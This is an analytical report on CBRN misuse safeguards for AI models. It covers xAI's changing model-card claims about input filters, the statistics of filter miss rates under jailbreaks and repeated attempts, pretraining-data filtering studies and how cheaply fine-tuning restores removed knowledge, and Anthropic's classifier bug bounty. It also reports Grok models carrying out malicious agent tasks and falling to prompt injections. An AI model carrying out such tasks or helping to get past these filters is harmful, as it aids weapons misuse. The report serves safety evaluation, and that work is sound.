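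The claim about where the filters run weakened in July. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says the model "may be augmented with runtime input and topical filters". That could mean the filters run in some places, at some times, or only if xAI switches them on. The card does give refusal rates for dangerous requests "with the full suite of safeguards enabled": 97.9% for biology, 96.7% for chemistry and 97.9% for radiological and nuclear items.

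Those rates describe the whole safeguard stack, because a refusal counts whichever layer produced it. The stack refused radiological and nuclear requests, which have no dedicated filter, as often as biology requests, which have one. Since a stack can score 97.9% without a topical filter, a score at that level is weak evidence that the biology filter works. The comparison doesn't show that the biology filter contributes nothing, because the test sets differ.

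xAI revised the Grok 4.5 card after six days, and two of the changes matter here. In the first version, xAI wrote that "the same production stack still applies as on other tool surfaces" when Grok 4.5 works with analysis tools, and that this stack included a check on biology-related inputs. The revision leaves the sentence out. The first version also described scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge as measured under the release safeguards, while the revision describes that part of the card as measured without any. The scores, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry, are identical. Both descriptions could be right if the safeguards never react to multiple-choice questions. Otherwise one of them was wrong, and a reader of the first version would have misunderstood what xAI had tested.

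xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) says the filters run "on some deployment surfaces", which xAI doesn't name. At release the model was available through xAI's API, its coding agent Grok Build, the code editor Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several outside gateways. The refusal rates rose to 100% for biology and chemistry and stayed at 97.9% for radiological and nuclear items. This time xAI doesn't say that the full suite of safeguards was on.

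In a year, xAI's wording went from "all product surfaces" to "some deployment surfaces". Coverage may have shrunk, xAI may have become more careful with the wording as the number of channels grew, or the earlier claim may never have been quite accurate. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), a post from September, still describes safeguards that reject harmful requests before they reach the model, but the outside tester LatchBio attributes Grok 4.6's refusals mainly to the model itself and not to input classifiers.

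xAI's own release rule doesn't oblige it to publish anything about the filter. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which took over the rule from the August framework, it may release a system if that system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. The rule applies to the system as a whole. A filter that misses 20% under attack can be part of a system that passes, provided the model refuses most of what gets through. The framework also doesn't specify whether the queries include jailbreaks.

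### The argument for reuse

xAI asserts that its filters stayed in place but doesn't argue that they worked equally well for the new model. The argument would have to run roughly as follows:

1. An input filter judges the user's request and never sees the model.
2. The filter hasn't changed since its last test.
3. The harmful requests that reach it are of the same kinds as before, in the same proportions.
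4. A missed request leads to no more harm with the new model than with the old one.

The first three premises together imply that the miss rate carries over to the new model. The fourth is also needed to conclude that the public is as safe as before, which is what people care about.

The first premise is close to true by definition, because a developer that runs the same classifier on the same prompts gets the same scores whichever model the classifier is protecting. Repeating the old test on an unchanged input filter will therefore reproduce the old result, which can confirm that the filter is still intact but provides no information about the new model. A useful retest has to use new requests or include the model.

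The premise may not fit xAI's filters. The company's framework lists both input and output filters, and its two most recent cards mention "input and topical filters", which could mean that topical filters are different from input filters. If any of the filters check the model's answers, the argument doesn't cover them.

Developers can check the second premise by keeping records. They adjust thresholds, rewrite rules and retrain classifiers, as Anthropic did twice with Fable's filter in 2026 and xAI did with Grok 4.1. An unchanged filter can also be switched off, as Anthropic found on its feedback platforms. A developer could show whether the filter has changed and whether it is running by publishing a version number for it and sending a few known test prompts through every product surface on the day of release.

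The third premise is where the miss rate itself can change. An overall miss rate is an average over different kinds of requests, weighted by how common each kind is. In the biology figures for Grok 4.1, the filter misses 3% of harmful requests without prompt injection and 20% of those with it. If 10% of harmful requests used prompt injection, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20%, or 4.7%. If 50% did, it would be 11.5%, more than twice as high, even though the filter and its miss rate for each kind of request were unchanged. The 10% and 50% shares are invented, since xAI hasn't said how often real users try prompt injection.

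For the fourth premise it helps to write out the expected harm as a product:

expected harm = harmful requests × miss rate × share of missed requests that the model answers × harm per answer

Reusing a filter holds at most one of the four factors constant. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, the filter misses 3% of them, and the model answers a tenth of the 30 that get through, which is three. If the next model attracts twice as many harmful requests and answers twice as large a share of those that get through, it will answer 12, even with the same filter and miss rate. The number could also fall if the new model is better at refusing.

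Reusing a filter can still be sensible, though the developer owes the public a new test. A filter that has been in service for a year has faced real attacks, and its developer has had time to correct it. xAI trains its filters partly on production data, which a new filter for a new product wouldn't have. When several models share a filter, one repair also protects all of them. Without reuse, the developer must either delay the model or replace a filter that has known weaknesses with one whose weaknesses nobody has found yet.

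### What a new model changes

The most awkward objection to reusing a filter is that the new model may correctly interpret harmful requests that the filter can't. A filter usually has to use much less compute than the model it protects, so it is usually less capable and can miss harmful requests that are hard to interpret. With an older model, these misses often didn't matter, because the model couldn't interpret the requests either and gave useless answers. If a stronger model can interpret them, the misses matter even though the filter's miss rate on those requests hasn't changed.

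To test this, a developer would write new harmful requests, including difficult ones, and give them to the new model with its safeguards off. It would keep the requests that drew a useful answer and measure the filter's miss rate, the share of those requests it lets through. xAI already has the tools for something similar, since it used Grok to generate adversarial attacks when training the Grok 4.1 filter. However, attacks written by Grok 4.1 may not prepare a filter well for guarding Grok 4.6.

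A stronger model can also do more harm with each request the filter misses. Grok 4.20 scored 67% on the cloning problems, up from 45% for Grok 4, and 66% on interpreting figures from biology papers, up from 29%. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, scores on practical laboratory questions rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, but scores on finding mistakes in lab protocols fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. Testing the filter can't show how much harm an answer does, so the developer also needs capability tests without safeguards, and preferably trials with people, like those Anthropic ran with participants planning a bioweapon. If the harm per answer doubles, the developer has to halve the filter's miss rate to keep the expected harm constant.

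xAI says that Grok 4.6 scores below its framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge. If so, a missed request matters less. But the only number the December 2025 framework sets for biology and chemistry is the answer rate of 1 in 20, which measures refusals and not knowledge, so readers can't check how far below the threshold the model is.

In a public summary of Grok 4.6's training content, xAI describes the model as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5", meaning further training of an existing model. Reusing evidence from an earlier model is easier to justify when the two models are closely related than when they belong to different generations. Even so, Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9% of requests on one public set of jailbreak tests, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5, while on xAI's own standard set the rate fell from 0.73% to 0.04%.

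Products change along with models. xAI measured its filter on single messages, when Grok 4.1 was available in consumer web and phone apps. Grok 4.6 launched everywhere except those apps. It accepts images, and in a coding agent it can read files, run programs and work through a long task with little further input from the user. It is then unclear what counts as the "request". A filter applied only to the user's message may miss the material that makes a task harmful, but applying it to everything means classifying text that is much longer and more unusual than the messages it was tested on. OpenAI's 2025 design for ChatGPT agent partly addressed this by also checking the agent's tool calls.

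The appropriate retest would give the system whole harmful tasks on each product surface, with files and tools available, and count how many it completes. Counting blocked prompts is a poor substitute, because an agent may take twenty steps after a single prompt, and one late block might be enough to stop it.

A new model may also attract different users. A coding agent reaches software engineers and an Excel add-in reaches office workers, and neither group is likely to be planning an attack. A model with a reputation for strong biology may attract more biologists and, among many legitimate users, perhaps more people with bad intentions. Developers can only learn this after release, by examining real traffic. Random sampling would be impractical because, if 10 requests in a million are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find one. A practical alternative is to run a slower,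 stronger classifier on stored conversations to find requests the live filter missed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5 after the gap on its feedback platforms. The resulting estimate would still exclude harmful requests that both classifiers miss.

The same change in users affects false alarms, because a filter that rarely interrupted the general public may often interrupt microbiologists. xAI says it considers the risk of refusing useful biological work "equally serious" to the risk of aiding misuse, yet none of the six cards includes a false alarm rate for the filter.

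The filter also depends on the model's own behaviour as backup. In chat, Grok 4.20 refused nearly everything in xAI's tests, but it did much worse on two tests of agents. In one, it carried out 30% of malicious tasks, compared with 14% for both Grok 4 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. In the other, prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4 and 5% for Grok 4.1. Neither test is about CBRN weapons, but the layer behind the filter had become weaker in some settings while the sentence about the filter stayed the same. A developer can measure this by running a single set of attacks through the whole stack and recording which layer stopped each one. That would also show how much the filter contributes, which can't be determined from the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 refusal rates.

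The case for reusing output filters is weaker than for input filters, because the argument's first premise doesn't apply to them. Output filters classify the model's answers, and a new model writes differently. Its answers may be longer or more technical, or take the form of a spreadsheet or code. A filter trained on the old model's prose could miss harmful answers in the new style or block harmless ones. The developer would need to collect answers from the new model with its refusals switched off, have experts label them and calculate both error rates again. Paying the experts is probably the main obstacle, since generating the answers is cheap.

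Anthropic's activation probe is tied even more closely to its model. Activations differ between models, so a probe trained on one would normally need retraining to work on another. The stronger classifier behind the probe would be easier to reuse, but it still depends on the style of the model's answers.

### Three sums

xAI's published figures invite a few calculations that are easy to get wrong. Each depends on assumptions that may not hold for real attackers.

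A filter that misses none of 100 harmful prompts in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)^100, which is just under 5% when *p* is 3%. That makes 3% roughly the upper limit on the miss rate at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of prompts, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent of each other and resemble what attackers send.

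This applies to the 0.00 for chemistry in November 2025 and to the two scores of 100% for Grok 4.6. xAI doesn't give the number of prompts for any of them. If it ran each prompt once, Grok 4.5's refusal rates of 97.9% and 96.7% would require at least 47 and 30 prompts, respectively. The real sets could be much larger. But if Grok 4.6 took the same chemistry test and it had only 30 prompts, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9.5%. The 0.00 is also slightly uncertain because 4 misses in 1,000 would round to 0.00.

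The second calculation combines two layers, the filter and the model itself. Under prompt injection, the Grok 4.1 filter missed 20% of biology requests. When xAI tested the reasoning version of the model with jailbreaks in the user's message, it answered 2% of harmful requests. If the layers fail independently, 0.20 × 0.02, or 0.4%, of attacks defeat both. The share could be as high as 2% if the filter misses every request the model answers. It could also be below 0.4% if each layer tends to catch what the other misses, and zero if it always does.

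These two rates come from different kinds of attack and different test sets, one about biology and the other about crime in general, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate for Grok 4.1. The true rate within the range depends on how similar the layers' weaknesses are. xAI used Grok to produce attacks for training the filter in 2025, and it used Grok 4.20 to produce attacks for the model's own training in 2026. If the two layers are trained on similar examples, they may share weaknesses, which would push the result towards 2%.

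The combined figure is especially unreliable when a filter is reused for a new model. The 20% might still apply, but the 2% and the degree of overlap are specific to the old model.

The third calculation covers an attacker who tries again after failing. With a miss rate of 20%, the chance that the filter stops ten tries in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 89%. The table repeats this calculation for the other rates in this section.

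| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 50 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% (both layers, independent failures) | 4% | 18% |
| 2% (both layers, coinciding failures) | 18% | 64% |
| 3% (filter only, direct biology requests) | 26% | 78% |
| 20% (filter only, biology with prompt injection) | 89% | over 99.9% |

The table's figures hold only if the tries are independent, which they probably aren't. An attacker who sends the same text ten times will usually get the same verdict each time, so the chance of success stays near 20%. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the table suggests. In the rows for the filter alone, "success" means only that the request reaches the model, which may still refuse.

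Ten tries at a 20% miss rate also produce eight blocks on average, which account monitoring should detect. If Anthropic is right that a non-expert needs dozens of answers, a single success isn't much use. The miss rate under attack is therefore a concern mainly where monitoring is weak or one answer would be enough.

### Reuse at Anthropic and OpenAI

Other developers also seem to reuse filters, though they are less explicit about it. Anthropic's broader and narrower biology filters each cover several models, but it is unclear from the summaries and posts described in the previous section whether the models in each group share a trained classifier or only a set of rules. Those documents include no retest of what either filter lets through.

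The comparison of biology blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is the closest thing to direct evidence on reusing a filter for a new model, but it covers false alarms, not misses.

The main jailbreak tests in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card ran without the deployed filters, so they can't serve as a retest of those filters, whether OpenAI kept them from 2025 or built them for Astra. This comparison doesn't cover Google.

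Reuse is easiest to justify for a small model such as Haiku 5.5, because a filter designed for more capable models is probably more than capable of understanding its conversations. An old miss rate is much weaker evidence for Astra or Mythos 5.2, which are more capable than any model their developers had when designing their first filters.

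## Experiments that remove CBRN text from training data

Removing CBRN text from the training data could limit the harm when a deployed filter misses a harmful request, because a model can't easily explain something it never learned. Developers say little about whether they do this for their commercial models, but researchers, including some at Anthropic, have tried it on smaller models and published the results.

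In these experiments, researchers train one model on ordinary data and another on similar data without the suspect text, then give both the same tests. Since the models are otherwise alike, a large difference in their scores probably comes from the missing text. None of the system cards discussed so far includes a comparison like this. The experiments are limited, though, because the models are much smaller than frontier ones and answering test questions is much easier than building a weapon.

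### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove CBRN text from training data. The team first needed a classifier that could recognize CBRN content and used little enough compute to run on an entire training corpus. It compared six methods, from matching a list of suspicious names to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply written rules. The team had no labelled documents to test them on, so it used language models to write harmful and harmless ones.

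Sonnet did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines recall and precision into one number, with a maximum of 1. A much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model to give every document a harmfulness score and removed those above a threshold.

The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. It drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. It measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge that is related to weapons work but not itself dangerous. Accuracy was 33.7% with unfiltered data and 30.8% with filtered data, with an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points on each figure.

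Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction. A model that knew nothing would still get 25% by guessing, a baseline that the post confirms, so only the points above 25% count as knowledge:

- without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 2.9 / 8.7, or 33%

A model that knew some answers and guessed the rest would have to know about 11.6 answers in every 100 to score 33.7%, and about 7.7, a third fewer, to score 30.8%. Measuring from chance is reasonable, but "33%" makes a change of three correct answers in a hundred sound large. If the 0.4 points are standard errors, which the post doesn't specify, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

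At the chosen filter threshold, the team found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or the ordinary chemistry and biology that an overly aggressive filter would damage first.

The team also tried adding Sonnet as a second filtering step after the small model, but this failed. The resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the machine-written ones on which Sonnet had scored highest. A classifier's score on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence of how well it will filter real ones.

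The post describes the model's size only as "medium". It also leaves open whether further training could restore the missing knowledge, which is the most important question for open-weight models.

### "Deep Ignorance"

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) addressed that question in the same month. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a group that builds open models), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on 550 billion tokens of text and published them.

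The filter has two stages. The first checks every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms and sends any document with at least two of them to the second, a classifier. Of roughly 410 million documents in the main training set, 8.42% reached the classifier. Running both stages on all the training data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training, so the extra computation is a weak argument against filtering.

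The paper also tests a "strong" filter that skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags. In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The researchers accepted this because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. Both filtered models in the main results used the list alone for most of their training. The classifier was used only for the final 50 billion tokens of the "weak" version. Using both stages throughout gave similar results.

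The researchers found a flaw in the biology part of WMDP. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, far above chance, and three other language models could all answer the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. The researchers also reported results without those 405 questions, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together and they calculate which answer it gives the highest probability.

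The table applies Anthropic's formula to both studies, using the strong filter for "Deep Ignorance".

| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Share of above-chance score removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, all biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, without the 405 guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 47% |
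| O'Brien and colleagues, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | all of it |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different scores for the third row, which would make the reduction 42%. Either way, the filtered model kept about half of its above-chance score on multiple-choice questions and none of it on the harder version. The paper suggests that models may learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, some of the 5.8 points that Anthropic's filtered model kept may also come from these tricks, and the filter may have removed more than a third of the model's real knowledge.

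Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered model 44.8% and the strongly filtered model 43.2%.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps, each a small update to the weights. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply after a model has learned the material, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the training more than ten times as long as the best of the earlier safeguards tested. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a rival safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a finished model processes harmful content.

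Ten thousand steps is still not much in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run ten thousand. They argue that suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create. But that sum includes writing the questions, so the text alone should cost less.

The filter gave no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered each one with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped in this test, which suggests that it and filtering complement each other. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

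### Filtering words instead of documents

Both studies removed whole documents, which is a crude method when only a sentence or two is worrying. An article about farming may include one paragraph on a disease, and a document-level filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole article. Models can also learn from fragments. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

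Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens from training data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Rathi is at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford is an independent researcher. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token to classify it, since a word like "virus" has different meanings in medical papers and computer manuals. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the more thorough version, a blank marker replaces them.

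Rathi and Radford removed medical text from training data as a stand-in for weapons content, and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. They used a stand-in because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The study's best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for its largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters. Trained on data with medical tokens removed, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Filtering out whole documents instead produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

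These ratios can be converted to model sizes, because computation in the kind of training the study used grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model was about as capable in medicine as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters. The equivalent for document filtering is about 330 million. Since 21 million is well below the size of the smallest model in the study, the 7,000 seems to come from extending a trend beyond the measured points, and the exact number is less reliable than the large gap between the two methods.

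The slowdown also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge, which Rathi and Radford tested separately. That test used medical text and compared filtering with unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than "Deep Ignorance" found. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different subjects, filters and rival safeguards, but they show that how well document filtering resists being undone depends on the setting.

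On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers to health questions were often fluent but nonsensical, and an AI judge rated them about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

### Larger models

Frontier models are much larger than any of these, and their developers usually don't disclose the exact sizes. The evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and a rare kind of computer code from the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The filtered versions fell further behind on the removed subjects as model size increased, while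 the gap on everything else stayed small. The nuclear physics result is useful because "Deep Ignorance" covered only biology.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models in research, and developers usually release the weights. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect viral proteins. As model size increased, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on this test, but nearly as much on non-viral proteins.

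The trend makes sense if larger models learn more from everything in their data and so lose more when some of it is missing. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, in which case filtering would start to work less well as models grew.

If a developer used ten times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues did, with the same miss rate and the same proportion of harmful text, its filter would let through ten times as much harmful text. Rathi and Radford also found that even small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier when the model was large enough, but it also reduced the model's general performance.

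A model might also work out the missing material from permitted text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question, along with how to extend filtering to more languages and to data other than text. Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence that models can recover filtered knowledge this way. They trained a filtered model further on measurements from non-viral proteins only, and it regained 63% of the performance it had lost in predicting viral mutations, compared with the unfiltered model before any such training. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model still performed worse.

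Further training on the viral proteins themselves restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single retraining run in "Deep Ignorance" would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has the data and the skill.

The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to size, which is a very crude assumption, a model 100 times larger than their biggest would cost up to $8,000 to retrain. That might deter a lone amateur but would be unlikely to deter an organized group. For open-weight models, filtering therefore delays attackers somewhat and raises the skill they need. How much it helps depends largely on how hard the removed text is to find.

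### What the tests measure

All of these results rely on indirect measures of practical help. Making a weapon requires choosing a method, getting materials, doing laboratory work and correcting mistakes, whereas a multiple-choice question tests whether the model recognizes a fact. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP doesn't directly measure the ability to help with biological weapons, which may also require skills such as interpreting images and using tools.

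The test could overstate or understate a filter's effect. A filter might remove the facts tested but leave the model able to troubleshoot an experiment, because the necessary skills come from ordinary biology. It might also reduce practical help more than the test shows, because such help requires many pieces of knowledge at once. As an invented example, suppose a plan has five steps and a filter lowers the model's chance of getting each one right from 90% to 70%. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right falls from 59% to 17%. The effect would be smaller for a user who can check each step.

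The trials described earlier, in which people planned a bioweapon with Claude's help, come closer to measuring how much a model could help an attacker. Running such a trial with filtered and unfiltered versions of the same capable model would give more convincing evidence about filtering than another multiple-choice score, but someone would have to pay to train a large model twice. None of the studies discussed here ran such a comparison.

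### The dispute over precision

Anthropic seems to have become less optimistic about filtering training data since publishing its experiment, whose results looked encouraging. In 2026, an employee who works on preventing misuse explained publicly why the company had decided against relying on this method for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had relatively small effects on the models' abilities, and removing more gave mixed results. The employee expected that making a model truly unhelpful for weapons work would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would become much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred deployed filters because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak.

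A co-author of "Deep Ignorance" replied that this was too little evidence to settle the matter. The employee hadn't said how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, how much related knowledge the models lost, which tests it used, or whether it had run every experiment or extrapolated some of the results. It also mattered whether Anthropic had replaced the documents it removed with harmless biology text, which had prevented most of the unintended loss of knowledge in the co-author's own work. The co-author said that a fairly simple filter in "Deep Ignorance" had lowered the WMDP score to near chance without noticeably hurting performance on ordinary biology questions.

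The reply is right about the missing details, but its evidence is weaker than it sounds. The filtered models were close to chance only on the version of the test that doesn't show the options together. The test of ordinary biology covered high-school and college material. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of it because it overlaps too much with WMDP. That was sensible for their purpose, but they didn't measure the loss in the advanced biology that both vaccine researchers and potential attackers use, where Anthropic's employee expected it to be worst.

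The two sides also have different models in mind. Anthropic wants to make a highly capable model with access to tools safe enough for the public, and it has other safeguards if filtering falls short. "Deep Ignorance" is mainly about open-weight models, for which there may be no better option. Filtering could therefore be worthwhile for such models but add little to a model like Anthropic's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to both sides. It calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but says it seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

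The "Deep Ignorance" co-author also suggested a way to avoid the trade-off. A developer could train one model on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy on the removed material for registered scientists. Roland and colleagues offer another version of this idea, which stores each sensitive subject in a separate module that the developer can switch off for most users. It performed about as well as filtering and needed one training run instead of five.

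Either approach would keep advanced biology available to scientists the developer has vetted. Unvetted students and researchers would still get the weaker model, and the developer would have to protect the full version from theft.

### When the model can search

The second objection from Anthropic's employee was that models increasingly look things up, so what they remember matters less. Better filtering of training data wouldn't address this. The company had also tried filtering the material its models retrieved, and didn't find that this gave enough assurance against misuse. The results with supplied passages in "Deep Ignorance" are consistent with the objection, at least for questions whose answer is in the text.

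O'Brien and colleagues respond that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is true of a single fact in a readable source, but the argument is weaker when the answer is spread over twenty technical papers, because a capable model could find, combine and explain them for someone who couldn't understand them alone.

Still, filtering training data could make the other safeguards more effective. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the relevant knowledge has to reason about the subject at length before it can help. That extra text gives a deployed filter more chances to detect misuse. This benefit applies only to products whose developer controls the filter.

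### Ignorance or refusal

When a model doesn't answer a question about a dangerous pathogen, it may never have learned the answer, or it may have learned the answer but refuse to give it. If the model is open-weight, an outsider has several ways to find out which.

One way to distinguish missing knowledge from refusal is to give the model questions with four possible answers and calculate the probability it assigns to each, without asking it to write a reply. Refusal training changes what a model writes, so a model that would refuse in conversation may still assign the highest probability to the correct answer. If the correct answer ranks first no more often than chance across hundreds of questions, the model probably lacks knowledge of the subject.

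A low score could also mean that the model is weak overall, so the tester needs a comparison, ideally with a model that differs only in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones for this purpose, but commercial developers rarely release such a pair. Without one, a tester can check whether the model does well in ordinary biology but badly on the suspect topics. This is weaker evidence because the suspect topics may just be harder.

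The tester can also train the model a little further and see how soon it produces the removed knowledge. If a few examples are enough, the model probably already had the knowledge and a later safeguard was hiding it, but if it needs many thousands, it is probably learning the material for the first time. This test takes little hardware on a 7-billion-parameter model but much more on the largest open-weight models.

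None of these methods works through an ordinary chat window, because the user of a closed model sees only the final text, after the system prompt, refusal training and deployed filters have shaped it. A refusal doesn't show that the model could otherwise have answered. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, the one trained without medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

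A correct answer is more informative than no answer, because it shows that the information reached the model somehow. But if the product can search the web, the answer may have come from there instead of the training data. A poor answer is also ambiguous. On Claude Fable, for example, Opus 5 takes over when the filter blocks a request, so a poor answer may have come from Opus 5, in which case it is not evidence of what Anthropic removed from Fable's training data.

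## Developers' own tests of deployed filters

Unlike an ordinary user, a developer can send the same prompts with the filter on and off to find out which layer stopped a request. It can also compare the answers with those of a model without safeguards to see how much an attacker would gain by getting past all of them. A developer's own tests could therefore be the best evidence about its filter, but their value depends on what the company chose to test and report.

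### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules they are based on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the first ones, which it has since replaced.

The rules list categories of harmful content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be useful but not to refuse, then writes requests and answers in every category. Language models paraphrase these examples, translate them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless requests collected from contractors so that the classifiers also learn to recognize ordinary use.

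This method suits a problem with few real examples, and the company can cover a new threat by editing the rules and generating more data. But invented examples may not resemble real ones. Chen and colleagues suspected this was why a classifier that had done best on machine-written documents failed to improve their training-data filter.

Anthropic used the examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

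p(complete answer is harmful | first *t* tokens)

If the classifier's score exceeds the threshold at any point, the answer stops there. Whether an answer is stopped therefore depends on its highest score, and a long answer has more chances to set off a false alarm than a short one. To prepare the classifier for this, Anthropic gradually shifts during training from grading each score separately to grading the highest score so far.

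### The 2025 results

The first large test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws. Anthropic recruited participants through HackerOne to attack a prototype filter guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They received ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got all ten answered.

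Anthropic graded the attempts with a marking scheme built from details that recurred in answers from models without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of a typical answer from those models. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an answer from a model without safeguards, no participant passed on more than six questions, even with all their reports combined.

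Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and summarize this as "over 3,000". They warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours. A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so although the test showed that a filter could withstand a lot of skilled effort, it did not show that a usable filter could.

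Anthropic then improved the method to reduce false alarms and built a filter for chemical weapons only. In tests with automated attacks, the filter raised the share that Claude blocked from 14% to over 95%. In a sample of 5,000 production conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

The 95% comes from 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the classifier's training data. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. But they were all variations on ten questions, and attempts at the same question probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also chose the filter's thresholds to catch the largest share of attacks in its own jailbreak dataset, so the filter may do somewhat worse on new attacks.

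The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant, and it applies only to the chemical weapons filter. When Anthropic used the improved method with its broader CBRN rules, the false alarm rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. The paper's best-known figures describe different filters. People spent thousands of hours attacking a filter that refused 44% of traffic, but the filter with few false alarms had faced only automated attacks.

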